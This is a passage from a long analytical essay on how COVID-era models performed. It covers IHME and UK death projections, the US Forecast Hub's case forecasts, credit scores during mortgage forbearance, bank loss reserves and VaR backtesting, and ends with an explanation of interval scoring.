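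They also objected to how much the projections changed. The model predicted 10,243 deaths for New York on 27 March and 15,546 three days later. IHME's Theo Vos replied that such changes were "well within the uncertainty bounds we predicted", as quoted in *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed*, a STAT story republished by KQED. The second New York figure did fall within the first range, 5,167 to 26,444, but a range that wide is of little use for deciding how many ventilators to order.

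Jewell and colleagues thought the IHME model might still be reliable in the short term. Statisticians at the University of Sydney and two American universities had tested this by comparing its next-day predictions with the deaths each state reported. IHME gave each prediction a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true number 95% of the time. Sally Cripps, who led the group, told STAT that the true number had been outside the range 70% of the time. The University of Sydney publicised the findings on 14 April, less than three weeks after the model's release.

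By then IHME had already changed how it calculated the intervals. According to *Appendix B*, the first intervals came from the model itself, so they reflected uncertainty about p, α and β but not the possibility that the bell curve was wrong. From about 5 April, the researchers based the intervals on how far the model's earlier predictions had missed. They don't say whether outside criticism prompted this.

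The new intervals contained more of the true values, mainly because they were much wider. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020) found that they contained 74% of New York State's daily death counts between early April and early May, although they should have contained 95%. The state's intervals typically ran from about 300 to 2,000 deaths a day.

### IHME changes its method

During April, the researchers also made the curve more flexible because they had seen long, flat peaks or uneven declines in some places. For places with enough data, they added up 13 copies of the bell curve, spaced two days apart, and used the data to set the weight of each copy. This could delay the decline, but only to a limited extent, because the last copy peaked 12 days after the original curve and every copy was falling after that.

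Deaths did not fall as predicted. In late April, IHME reported that daily deaths were "not falling very quickly after the peak", according to GeekWire's *Coronavirus modelers raise projected U.S. death toll*. On 4 May, just under six weeks after the first release, IHME (2020) replaced the US model with a hybrid that used the fitted death curve as its first stage and an SEIR model as its second. An SEIR model can project a new rise in infections if people start to meet more often.

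| Date of projection | US deaths by end of July or early August | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | 81,114 | 38,242–162,106 |
| Mid-April | about 68,000 | 30,188–175,965 |
| Paper posted on 26 April | 60,308 | 34,063–140,381 |
| 4 May, hybrid model | 134,475 | 95,092–242,890 |

The official count was already above 68,000 on the day of the change and passed 150,000 at the end of July. The new central projection was still too low, but it was much closer than the old ones, and its range included the true number.

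In its press release, IHME attributed the increase mainly to people moving around more as states relaxed their restrictions. Ruth Etzioni, a disease modeller at the Fred Hutch cancer centre in Seattle, disputed this the next day (Etzioni, 2020, *Giving Models and Modelers a Bad Name*). She noted that the update had also raised the number of bell curves to 29, which made projected deaths fall more slowly. She thought this change alone could explain much of the increase. Her best evidence came from Washington State, where policy and travel had barely changed during April, yet the updated model no longer suggested that the state could safely reopen by 28 May.

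IHME's technical update partly supports her. In the text that WNC Times reprinted, the institute attributed the increases in the five states with the highest projected tolls partly to new death data and to modelling changes that produced longer peaks and slower declines. Etzioni acknowledged that the update mentioned both causes, but said the model changes never made the headlines. A reader of the press release would have concluded that the public's behaviour had changed, without learning that the researchers had also corrected a mistake.

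Outsiders identified the faulty assumption within days and measured the failure within three weeks, but only IHME could change its model. We can't tell how much the critics sped up the change, because IHME would probably have had to make it anyway after the death counts in late April.

Modelling transmission did not guarantee an accurate projection either. An SEIR model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, praised in the STAT article, had projected that US cases would level off at about 600,000. The count was already 650,000 when the article came out, and it kept rising for months.

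### Britain's 4,000 deaths a day

On 31 October 2020, the British government announced a second lockdown for England at a press conference. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, presented a graph of four scenarios for the winter, the highest of which reached more than 4,000 deaths a day. The graph's title included the label "early working analysis" and the assumption that policy and behaviour would not change, according to the Science Media Centre, which collects experts' comments for journalists.

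Weeks earlier, Public Health England and Cambridge University had produced the projection of 4,000 deaths a day. Lord Rooker told the House of Lords on 9 November that, according to the small print, the information was from early October (Parallel Parliament's *Covid-19*, 2020). The projection was therefore old enough to check against actual deaths. It had put deaths at 1,000 a day by the end of October, but the BBC's *Covid: Regulator criticises data used to justify lockdown* reported that the actual average was about a quarter of that.

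It isn't clear who first compared the projection with the actual deaths. Whoever prepared the slide must have known the projection was an early version, because the slide labelled it as one. But viewers had little chance to notice the label during a broadcast, and Rooker complained that the presenters gave no sources and that journalists couldn't ask follow-up questions. The BBC reported the mismatch within about a week, and members of the Lords then asked a minister why the government had shown the graph.

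On 5 November, the Office for Statistics Regulation criticised the government for not releasing the data and assumptions behind the projection. Vallance expressed "regret" if the handling of the data had caused public concern (Osborne, 2020, *Sir Patrick Vallance publicly warned over use of 'reasonable worst-case scenario'*). If the government had published the projection's date and assumptions prominently, anyone could have made the comparison that evening.

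Officials did correct slides that showed a different projection, which covered only the next few weeks and put deaths at up to 1,500 a day by early December. City A.M.'s *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown* reports that the Government Office for Science found an error and reduced the top of the range to just under 1,000. Vallance had told viewers that these shorter projections offered "greater certainty" than the long-term ones.

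The outdated graph doesn't show that the lockdown was a mistake. According to the Science Media Centre's commentary, hospital admissions were doubling every 17 days, and newer projections showed the second wave exceeding the first without further action. England and Wales registered 1,397 COVID-19 deaths in the last week of October, or about 200 a day. If deaths had kept doubling at the same pace as admissions, they would have reached about 830 a day five weeks later and 4,000 a day in mid-January.

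Another official warning had been too low. In September, critics attacked Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, for saying that there could be 200 deaths a day by mid-November. The microbiologist Simon Clarke noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the ONS release on deaths registered* (2020) that deaths had roughly reached that level two weeks early. He thought the outdated projection had confused the public about how serious the situation was.

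### Scoring a forecast that people act on

The 4,000-a-day projection assumed nothing would change, but England tightened local restrictions during October, and Vallance said these had slowed the epidemic. Part of the gap between the projected 1,000 deaths a day and the actual 250 or so may therefore be due to the restrictions rather than a mistake in the model.

A published forecast can also change the outcome. If a model predicts 1,000 deaths and frightened people stay at home, only 400 may die. The forecast then looks much too high, though it may have been right about what would have happened without it. A low forecast can have the opposite effect. Etzioni writes that when IHME cut its projection to about 60,000 deaths in early April, people protested that the shutdown had been an overreaction and pressed politicians to end it. If that led to more infections, the low forecast contributed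 to its own error. A hospital model can also look wrong when doctors save the patients it flags.

The philosopher Andrew Schroeder defended IHME with a related argument (Schroeder, 2021, *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*). He distinguishes a forecast, which estimates what will happen, from a conditional projection, which estimates what would happen under stated conditions. IHME's website described its figures as projections "assuming full social distancing through May 2020". Much of the United States never had such strict measures, so the actual death toll can't show that the projection was wrong. Schroeder also points out that Germany, with about a quarter of the US population, had 9,000 deaths in its first wave. At the same rate, the United States would have had about 36,000, so an estimate of 60,000 was not absurd for a country that acted firmly.

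Schroeder had been a visiting fellow at IHME and had published with its director, Christopher Murray, though he said they had not spoken since the pandemic began. Murray's own statement, "We were willing to make a forecast", doesn't support the defence. IHME had also built the model to help hospitals plan, and hospitals needed to know how many patients would actually come.

The defence also doesn't explain the bad next-day predictions. People who die tomorrow usually caught the virus weeks ago, so tomorrow's deaths hardly depend on whether a state closes its shops next week or how people react to today's forecast. The Sydney group's test is therefore much better evidence against the early model than the total for August is.

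Modellers could also rerun an old model with the restrictions that governments actually imposed, much as California's grid operator reran its model with the actual weather. But nobody can measure how careful people are as well as a thermometer measures temperature. Phone-location data show how much people travel, but not whether they meet indoors or wear masks.

### The Forecast Hub and its case forecasts

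In April 2020 the flu forecasters launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which mostly avoided these problems by collecting forecasts for only a few weeks ahead. More than 90 research groups eventually contributed. Each team submitted a range of possible values with probabilities, and the Hub combined them into an ensemble, usually by taking the median of the teams' figures at each probability level. The CDC published the results every week.

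The Hub scores a forecast by adding up penalties for its intervals. Each penalty grows with the interval's width and with the distance by which it misses the true value. For a 95% interval, the penalty is the width plus 40 times that distance. If a team predicts 800 to 1,200 cases and 1,300 occur, the penalty is 400 + 40 × 100 = 4,400. A more cautious range of 500 to 1,500 would have received a penalty of only 1,000. The Hub compares each score with that of a simple baseline, which predicts that next week's number will equal this week's and adds a wide margin of error.

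By this measure, the combined death forecasts did well. Reich and colleagues found that the forecasts' average penalty was 33% smaller than the baseline's one week ahead and 47% smaller at a longer range. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* found that the ensemble was the most consistently accurate source of death forecasts from April 2020 to October 2021.

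Case forecasts were much worse when case numbers changed direction. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) analysed 9.7 million forecasts in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, fewer than half of the ensemble's 95% intervals for states and territories contained the true number, even one week ahead. This also happened when the Delta and Omicron variants spread. Teams generally predicted too few cases while numbers were rising and too many while they were falling. Only 7 of 22 teams beat the baseline at state level.

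Lopez and colleagues explain that deaths are easier to predict than cases because case counts rise several weeks before deaths do, while cases have no such early signal. Only three of the 26 models they evaluated assumed that people's behaviour would change during the forecast period.

In response, the Hub's directors cut the official case forecasts from four weeks ahead to two on 6 September 2021, and to one three weeks later. They also limited hospital forecasts to 14 days. They hadn't set any criteria in advance. After looking at the charts, they settled on an informal rule that a forecast was unfit to publish if its 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the true values for more than three weeks in a row.

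The CDC stopped posting case forecasts altogether in December 2021, 13 months after the first serious failure, although the people running the Hub could check each forecast within weeks. In the last set it posted, the true numbers fell outside the 95% intervals in most places, even one week ahead. In January 2022 the CDC said it would keep collecting forecasts but would not publish summaries until they showed "sustained improvements in performance" (HHS's *COVID-19 Forecasts*, 2022).

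The failures were irregular, which makes the delay easier to understand. Reich and colleagues write that forecasts three or four weeks ahead could look accurate for many months before failing badly. In June 2021, between waves, the case forecasts had small errors. The directors also spent much of their time trying to repair the ensemble by giving some teams more weight than others, but the gains were too small to justify changing the official version. If they had written down their three-week rule in 2020 and had software apply it, the software might have warned them during the first winter.

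It is debatable whether withdrawing the forecasts helped. On average over the whole period, the combined case forecasts were better than the baseline, even four weeks ahead. Guessing that next week would be like this week would usually have been less accurate. But people can easily see that such a guess ignores turning points, while a published forecast with a 95% interval may lead them to think that experts have ruled out a sudden surge. The directors could have widened the intervals instead, but they worried that this might make the forecasts useless for decisions.

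The team behind LNQ-ens1 did better than the ensemble. It combined three machine-learning models and chose their weights by hand each week, based on how well they had done the week before. De Vilmarest and Goude made similar changes by hand in the electricity contest, and their results got slightly worse. Lopez and colleagues couldn't determine whether LNQ-ens1 did well because of the hand weighting, the models or the data. The LNQ-ens1 team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before Delta became widespread, so it missed two of the hardest tests.

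The Hub stopped accepting case forecasts in February 2023, and the CDC's later COVID-19 forecasts cover hospital admissions. In England, forecasters predicted admissions for several respiratory diseases two weeks ahead during the winter of 2024–25. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* found that their 90% intervals often contained close to 90% of the true values. The flu intervals contained fewer in mid-November, when admissions began to rise earlier than the forecasters expected.

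## March 2020 to 2023: credit scores and bank risk models during payment relief

Lenders may have to wait two years to check a credit score's prediction, while epidemic forecasters could compare most of their short-term predictions with the actual numbers within weeks. The Equifax Risk Score, one of several US credit scores, estimates how likely a borrower is to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within the next 24 months (Kowalik, Liu and Wang, *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak*, Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, 2021).

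Companies that sell credit scores keep their formulas secret but publish rough weights. According to FinRegLab's *Disaster-Related Credit Reporting Options* (2020), 35% of a FICO score, the best-known kind, depends on whether the borrower has paid past bills on time, and 30% on how much the borrower owes. The rest depends on how long the borrower has had credit, the types of credit used, and new borrowing. One account more than 30 days late can lower a score by 40 to 100 points.

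In an ordinary recession, people lose their jobs and miss payments, so their credit scores fall. In 2020, the average score in the United States rose even though unemployment reached a record 14.8%.

### Missed payments that counted as paid

The CARES Act, which became law on 27 March 2020, let homeowners with federally backed mortgages pause or reduce their payments, an arrangement called forbearance. It also automatically paused payments on student loans held by the Department of Education. Many lenders voluntarily offered forbearance on credit cards and car loans.

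The law also required lenders that granted forbearance to keep reporting the account to credit-reporting companies with the status it had before, so an account that was up to date stayed "current" while the borrower paid nothing. Some records even improved. About 8% of mortgage borrowers in forbearance were already behind when they entered it, and lenders then reported the vast majority of them as current, according to Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores 'May Lose Some Power' After Covid* (2021).

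Suppose two homeowners both have a score of 640 in March. One keeps her job and pays her mortgage every month, while the other loses his job and pauses his payments until September. Both files then show six more months of a mortgage in good standing, and if nothing else in them differs, the formula gives both homeowners the same score.

This is a change in the link between inputs and outcome, because "current" used to mean that the borrower had paid. The relief also affected the outcome lenders would use to check the score. While the second homeowner was in forbearance, his mortgage could not be recorded as 90 days late, so a lender comparing scores with recorded late payments would have found nothing wrong with his score.

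Kowalik and colleagues compared households that had stopped paying their mortgage in March 2020 and still weren't paying in September with households that had paid throughout. In the quarter of households with the lowest credit scores, the non-payers' scores ended up only 4.8 points below the payers'. In the top quarter, the gap was 1.5 points.

### Why scores rose

The New York Fed published the most quoted figures on 19 May 2021, nearly fourteen months after the law. Liberty Street Economics' *What's Next for Forborne Borrowers?* (2021), a post on the bank's research blog, found that the credit scores of mortgage borrowers who had taken forbearance had risen by 14 points on average since March 2020, compared with 7 points for those who hadn't. Mortgage borrowers who started below 620, the range that lenders call subprime, gained 57 points. Some of that 57-point gain would probably have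 happened anyway, because many people with very low scores have just had an unusually bad year. The researchers warned that scores might temporarily become a less reliable measure of who was creditworthy.

Economists within the Federal Reserve System disagreed about how much of the general rise in credit scores came from forbearance. *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020* (Goodman, Li and colleagues, 2021) attributed most of the rise to forbearance. Scores had risen most at the bottom of the range, starting shortly after March. The lowest-scoring quarter of borrowers had hardly reduced their total debt, but their recorded late payments had fallen, most of all on mortgages and student loans, the two kinds of debt for which the law required forbearance.

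The Boston paper instead attributed the rise mainly to lower credit card utilization, which is a borrower's balance divided by the card's limit. A drop of 10 percentage points in utilization was associated with a rise of about 9 points in the score. Utilization fell as people spent less during lockdowns and received government payments. The paper estimated that this explained about 30% of the rise in scores for the lowest-scoring tenth of households and 40% to 45% for the others.

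They also estimated how much forbearance had contributed to the rise. In 2019, households that missed a quarter's mortgage payments had lost 11 to 14 points. In 2020, households in forbearance lost about one. But fewer than 2% of all households were in mortgage forbearance and not paying. If each of them had lost another 13 points, the average for all households would have been only 0.02 × 13 = 0.26 points lower, and would still have risen by 4.14 points in the second quarter of 2020, rather than 4.4.

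That calculation leaves out student loans. The 13-point penalty is also smaller than FinRegLab's figure of 40 to 100 points for a single late account. This may be because the Boston researchers averaged the scores of two people in each household and inferred missed payments from balances that hadn't gone down. If the penalty were 100 points, mortgage forbearance could explain up to 2 of the 4.4 points.

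The two explanations also overlap. Liberty Street Economics' *What Happens during Mortgage Forbearance?* (2021) found that borrowers in forbearance tended to pay down their other debts. If a family skips a $1,500 mortgage payment and puts the money towards its credit card, the Boston method attributes the higher score to card use, even though forbearance freed up the money.

The cause of a higher score matters to a lender because paying off a card really does improve a borrower's position, at least until the government payments stop, while leaving missed payments off the record does not. Both papers conclude that lenders had reason to be wary of the scores of people in forbearance, though the papers differ on how much these people contributed to the national average.

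### Whether scores still ranked borrowers

CU Times (2021) described an early test by TransUnion, one of the three big US credit-reporting companies. TransUnion found 32.4 million people who had been in a forbearance or other hardship programme between April and September 2020, then selected the 1.3 million whose scores had risen and who opened a new credit card in the last three months of the year. It compared them with people whose scores had also risen but who had stayed out of such programmes, weighted to have the same mix of scores. The table gives the share of each group that paid at least one bill 30 days late in the six months after opening the card.

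| Group | All scores | Subprime (300–660) | Super prime (781–850) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the programme by 30 September | 4.8% | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| Still in it, or went back | 4.9% | 8.7% | 0.7% |
| Never joined one | 5.1% | 8.5% | 0.7% |

People who had left hardship programmes paid late no more often than people who had never joined one. In both groups, people with low scores paid late about ten times as often as people with high scores. Among people with similar scores, then, a lender could predict very little from whether someone had been in a programme.

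This is reassuring, but the test was easy to pass. It included only people approved for a card while banks were rejecting many applicants, so the banks had probably already excluded some of the riskiest. Government support continued during much of the six months. Every group also consisted of people whose scores had risen, so the test couldn't reveal a problem that all the groups shared. If stimulus payments had raised everyone's score beyond what their finances justified, the three rows would still look alike.

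Sánchez and Mori (2023), of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, looked for that kind of problem in *The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise in Credit Card Delinquency*. They followed people whose score had been below 600 three years earlier and above 600 one year earlier. Before the pandemic, this group's late card payments moved much like the whole population's. Afterwards the gap between the two widened and stayed wider than in the past. People who crossed 600 during the pandemic were apparently in worse financial shape than people who crossed it in other years.

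The economists call this evidence suggestive. They show the gap only in charts, and rising prices and interest rates in 2022 may have hit people with little savings hardest. But the gap is consistent with the idea that scores still ranked borrowers fairly well while the support lasted, and were too high for some of them once it ended. The paper appeared in September 2023, three and a half years after the CARES Act.

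### What lenders changed by hand

Before such studies came out, lenders were already overriding the scores by changing their rules about who got credit. They couldn't quickly fix the scores, because even routine updates to scoring models usually take the industry several years, according to FinRegLab.

Banks began tightening those rules in March 2020, with the first wave of layoffs, according to Fox Business' *'Flying blind into a credit storm'*, a reprint of a June 2020 Wall Street Journal report. By early April, 33% of the banks in a Federal Reserve survey had raised their minimum scores for credit cards in the previous three months, up from 14% in January. In the next survey, the Federal Reserve's *The July 2020 Senior Loan Officer Opinion Survey on Bank Lending Practices* (2020), the share of banks that had raised minimum scores exceeded the share that had lowered them by at least 50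 percentage points. The gap between the shares that had cut and raised card limits was also at least 50 points.

JPMorgan Chase stopped taking applications for home equity credit lines, and Wells Fargo stopped making car loans through independent dealers, as the consultancy Bain noted in *How Banks Can Defuse the Nonperforming Loan Time Bomb*. Card companies mailed 316 million offers in February and 74 million in May. Breeden (2025) writes in *Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring* that many lenders replaced their own sophisticated scores with a simple cutoff on a credit-reporting company's score, or with a short series of yes-or-no rules.

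Raising the minimum credit score helps only if scores still rank borrowers correctly. A lender that raises its minimum from 660 to 700 turns away a careful borrower with 680 but still accepts someone with 710 who hasn't paid a mortgage bill since March.

Lenders needed other data to find that second borrower. Some looked at the money going into and out of customers' deposit accounts. Others considered using mobile phone records to see who had visited an unemployment office. FICO introduced an index of how well a borrower was likely to cope with a downturn, and TransUnion sold data on who had received payment relief, though lenders couldn't legally use it to refuse anyone credit. These companies had a commercial interest in the new data, and none reported how much it improved lenders' predictions.

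Lenders also tried to correct for misleading scores by using the codes in credit reports that mark an account as affected by a disaster or in forbearance, but this reportedly created new errors in some cases. Before the pandemic, the codes mostly applied to people in areas hit by hurricanes and other natural disasters. Then borrowers deferred payments on more than 100 million accounts in three months, and lenders recorded the deferrals in different ways. FinRegLab mentions reports that at least three mortgage companies had added the forbearance code to the records of customers who had only called to ask about forbearance. Some lenders were reportedly refusing to refinance the mortgages of people with such codes, even if they had made every payment.

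### Evidence of failure, or the news

When lenders began tightening in March, they knew about the layoffs and expected more people to default. They can't have been reacting to measured errors in their models. Lenders report payments in batches, so a bill due on 30 March would not have appeared as 30 days late until May at the earliest, and the 24 months over which the Equifax score makes its prediction had barely started.

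By June lenders had a more specific reason to doubt credit scores, because they knew the law was keeping missed payments off borrowers' records. Michael Abbott of the consultancy Accenture told the Wall Street Journal that banks could not tell "who is going to pay and who isn't". This was a sound objection to the scores' inputs, but it still did not show how wrong the scores were. In the July survey, banks' main reasons for tightening lending to businesses included a worse or more uncertain economic outlook. The survey's summary gives no reasons for consumer loans.

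The caution probably prevented some bad lending. Goodman and colleagues found that people whose scores had risen most did not borrow much more, and that applicants in the lowest quarter were much less likely than before to get new credit. So the higher scores didn't lead to a surge in loans in 2020, although demand for credit had also fallen.

Lenders expected defaults to rise, but default rates stayed unusually low through the recession and the early recovery. Some of the people banks turned away in April 2020 would have repaid, though there is no way to know how many.

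Online lenders to small businesses went further and largely stopped lending. Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz studied a website where small firms could apply to dozens of such lenders at once. Applications in March 2020 were double those of a year earlier, and the applicants' credit scores were no worse. Yet a typical applicant's chance of an offer fell from 48.2% to 14.4% during March, and by the last week of the month the number of new loans was 80% lower than in February.

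The three economists have explained this in two ways. In *Models behaving badly* (2025), they argue that lenders kept using their old models, unadjusted, until the lenders recognised that the models no longer fitted and stopped lending. That would be a clear case of people catching a failing model within weeks. But in a 2022 revision of *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (2021), they had concluded that most of the fall happened because lenders ran short of money. These firms have no depositors and rely on investors and credit lines, and that funding can stop when existing loans lose value.

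The details fit a shortage of money at least as well as distrust of the models. A typical lender kept lending at its February pace and then stopped almost completely, hardly changing its terms first and cutting off strong and weak applicants alike. The lenders with the riskiest customers mostly stopped lending first, while more cautious ones kept making offers, sometimes to the same applicants. But a manager who distrusted a model might also switch it off all at once, and sooner if the customers were risky. The records of offers and loans can't show what the managers were thinking.

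### What British banks reported

In August 2020 the Bank of England surveyed 26 banks, 17 of them British and nine foreign with operations in the UK. Together they held about 88% of all UK bank assets. Around 35% of the banks (about nine) said that the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse, according to the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models used by UK banks?* (2021).

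In *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking*, Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) named rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance as the likely causes. They said these changes had also forced banks to recalibrate traditional models. Even so, half of the banks said the pandemic had made machine learning more important to them, and none said it had made it less important.

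The 35% figure doesn't show how many credit models failed. Banks also used machine learning to spot money laundering and answer customers, and the survey didn't record which models had suffered or by how much. The other banks' models may also have worsened. A bank whose borrowers were on payment holidays in August 2020 had few outcomes with which to check a credit model, so it could honestly report no decline.

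The British government fully guaranteed a large group of business loans, called Bounce Back Loans, and let banks make them without assessing whether the borrower could repay. Banks didn't have to rely on unreliable models to approve these loans because taxpayers took on the risk. Banks later used machine learning to look for the riskier loans among those they had already made.

### Reserves for losses that didn't come

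Banks also use models to decide how much money to set aside for loans that customers won't repay. A simple version multiplies three numbers:

expected loss = chance of default × share of the balance lost in a default × balance

Suppose a bank's card customers owe $50 million in total. If the bank expects 4% of them to default and expects to lose 80% of what those customers owe, it needs a reserve of $1.6 million. Many models estimate the chance of default partly from unemployment. If the jump in unemployment triples that estimate to 12%, the reserve rises to $4.8 million.

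In past recessions, people who lost their jobs often stopped paying their debts. In 2020 many of them received stimulus payments and larger unemployment benefits, and could pause their loan payments through forbearance. Models that relied on the old link between unemployment and default therefore predicted far too many defaults. Models that relied on recent missed payments predicted too few, because forbearance made borrowers look safer than they were.

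Bank staff could correct either kind of model with an overlay, an amount they add to or subtract from its estimate. In the example, they might judge that relief will prevent half of the extra defaults and lower the estimate by $1.6 million to $3.2 million. If only 3% of customers default, the bank loses $1.2 million, and the overlay has reduced the overestimate from $3.6 million to $2 million. But the staff have no data on how such relief works in a pandemic, and they might have added money instead if they had expected the support to end early.

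Banks had little chance to learn from experience in time. According to ABI's *As Big U.S. Banks Let Customers Delay Payments, Loan Losses Remain Unclear*, Bank of America's chief financial officer, Paul Donofrio, said that large card losses would appear only 180 days after forbearance programmes ended. The Bank for International Settlements brief *Payment holidays in the age of Covid* (2020) pointed out that borrowers would still have to repay the deferred amounts. In June 2020 the Federal Reserve warned that the biggest US banks could lose up to $700 billion on loans in a prolonged downturn.

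So banks set aside large sums for loan losses in the first quarter of 2020. American Banker's *Bankers forced to play guessing game as loan deferrals mount* describes these provisions as a mixture of modelling and "a hefty dose of guesswork". The expected wave of defaults did not arrive during the recession or the early recovery. The reserves may still have been reasonable, because a reserve is supposed to reflect what a bank can reasonably expect, and in April 2020 nobody could count on a vaccine within the year or on further rounds of government support. To judge whether a bank's overlay improved on its model's estimate, outsiders would need to see that estimate separately from the total reserve, as with New York's electricity forecasts.

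### Trading models with a built-in alarm

The same banks also had a kind of model they could check every day. Value at Risk (VaR) estimates how much a bank could lose on its investments, such as shares and bonds. A one-day VaR of $50 million at the 99% level means that the bank should lose more than $50 million on only one trading day in a hundred, or about 2.5 days in a year of about 250 trading days.

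Bank regulators use this as an automatic test. Under rules developed in 1996 by the Basel Committee, an international group of supervisors, a bank counts its breaches over the past 250 trading days. It calculates each day's loss as if it had kept the previous day's investments unchanged, so that profits from new trades can't hide a bad estimate. The count sets a multiplier that affects how much capital the bank must hold against losses. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes the US version. A bank with up to four breaches has a multiplier of 3. A fifth breach raises it to 3.4, and each further breach adds 0.1 or 0.15 until the multiplier reaches 4, the maximum, at ten breaches.

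The bank applies the multiplier to the sum of its current VaR and a second VaR based on a past crisis. If the two add up to $300 million, the bank needs $900 million of capital after four breaches and $1.2 billion after ten. If breaches are independent, a sound model has about an 11% chance of five or more in a year through bad luck, but only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of ten or more.

In the first quarter of 2020, the nine most important banks in the US sample had 57 breaches, an average of 6.3 each. That is about ten times what sound models should produce in three months, and most of the breaches came in March. UBS in Switzerland had only three, according to finews.asia's *Credit Suisse Wins Breather Over Risk Spike*. Each breach was on record within about a day and the rules fixed the consequences in advance, so nobody had to notice a pattern or complain to a committee.

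Regulators then gave banks relief from the extra capital that these breaches required, but left the models in use. *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020), issued by the UK regulator on 30 March, let banks offset the extra capital with a reduction elsewhere. The European Central Bank (2020) followed on 16 April with temporary relief, to be reviewed after six months. US regulators froze the multipliers at their level from the end of 2019 until 30 September 2020, and later disregarded every breach between 6 and 27 March. The freeze spared banks about $3.3 billion in capital requirements, 9% of the total for market risk.

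Regulators feared that banks facing higher requirements in the middle of a crash would cut back on trading and lending and worsen the downturn. They also blamed the market rather than the models. To test that view, Abboud and colleagues calculated how several standard methods would have performed on an equal mix of US shares, government bonds and company bonds. Historical simulation bases its limit on the worst days of the past year, while GARCH raises its limit after volatile days.

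| Method | Breaches, first quarter of 2020 |
|---|---|
| GARCH, refitted daily | 6 |
| GARCH, settings from 2019 | 9 |
| Historical simulation | 9 |
| GARCH, settings from 2019 and data a week old | 11 |
| Nine banks' own models, on their own investments | 6.3 on average |

The banks did about as well as the best of these methods, on more complicated portfolios, which supports the decision not to single them out for punishment. But it doesn't mean their models were working, because every available method had far too many breaches and was therefore out of date. In the GARCH model, the best-fitting weight on the latest shock rose from 0.29 to 0.39 during March. Daily refitting, which needs no human judgment, would have avoided three of the nine breaches. The banks' average may also make their models look better than they were, since banks tended to set their limits cautiously in normal times.

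There is also evidence that some banks' models took in new information too slowly. *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023) found that breaches in the previous ten trading days helped predict further breaches, and did so more strongly during the crisis. If a model took in new information properly, a breach on Monday would not make one on Thursday more likely. US regulators removed all breaches in a three-week window, so they treated banks with slow models the same as banks with good ones. Abboud and colleagues, who defend the decision, worked for the Federal Reserve, one of the agencies that made it.

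It is hard to say whether the relief helped, because no similar group of banks went without it. The largest banks made money on trading that month once their new trades are included, so they might have coped with the higher requirements.

### Reusing the pandemic years

Lenders building new credit scores still have to decide what to do with their records from 2020 and 2021. According to Breeden, most have either left those years out or used them without adjustment. Leaving them out wastes data from an unusually severe shock. Using them unadjusted may make certain borrowers look safe when it was payment relief that kept them from defaulting.

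Breeden proposes separating the effects of the period from those of the borrower. His starting point is a formula for the chance that a loan falls 60 days behind for the first time in a given month:

log-odds of default = F(age of loan) + G(date the loan began) + H(current date)

F captures how risk varies with a loan's age, G how it varies with the year the loan was made, and H whatever affects all loans in a particular month, such as a lockdown or a stimulus payment. Nobody has to explain why H moved or find an economic statistic that tracks it. The three can't be fully separated, because a loan's age is the current date minus its starting date, so Breeden assumes H has no long-term trend. He then holds F and H fixed while the software estimates how much each borrower's credit score, debts and other details matter. H is a more elaborate version of the pandemic indicator that Fildes and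 colleagues recommended for shops, with a separate value for every month.

He tested this on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy many US home loans. He measured accuracy with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking. The adjustment raised the coefficient by about 0.28 for 2020–21. That is equivalent to ranking about 14 percentage points more pairs correctly, the measure Michigan's researchers used for sepsis. In calmer years the adjustment made almost no difference, and a machine-learning method did little better than a simple regression.

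Breeden works for a company that builds such models, and the measured gain may overstate how much the model would have helped a lender at the time. H is the same for every loan in a given month, so it can't help rank borrowers within that month. If the test ranked loans from different months together, some of the improvement may come from identifying bad months rather than risky borrowers. The test also used values of H that Breeden estimated from data running to 2024, whereas a lender in April 2020 would have had to guess them.

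## 2020 to 2023: human forecasts and adjustments scored against models

Bank officers who thought a loss model was too pessimistic and grid forecasters who corrected a model by hand had to choose a better number, but banks and grid operators left little evidence of how well they chose. Epidemic researchers left a clearer record. They asked people for dated forecasts with probabilities, and some compared these with models' forecasts of the same numbers.

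### How the scoring works

The US Forecast Hub's penalty for a 95% interval is one case of a general rule. For a range that should contain the true number with probability 1 − α, the penalty is:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the true number falls outside the range)

l and u are the lower and upper ends of the range, and a lower score is better. The rule multiplies the miss by 20 for a 90% range, where α is 0.1, and by 4 for a 50% range, where α is 0.5.

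Suppose two people both expect 10,000 cases next week. One gives a 90% range of 9,000 to 11,000 and the other a range of 6,000 to 14,000. If 13,000 cases occur, the first person scores 2,000 + 20 × 2,000 = 42,000 and the second scores 8,000, which is better because lower scores are better. If 10,500 occur, the first person scores 2,000 and the second again scores 8,000.

Most of the studies that compared people with models used the weighted interval score, which combines several ranges with the central forecast:

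WIS = [½ × |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½)

Here y is the true number, m is the central forecast, K is the number of ranges and ISₖ is the interval score of each range. If the true number is 13,000 cases and only the 90% range is used, the two people score 2,400 and about 1,270, even though their central forecasts were the same. If a forecaster gives no range, the score is the absolute difference between m and y.

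### Experts and the public in early 2020

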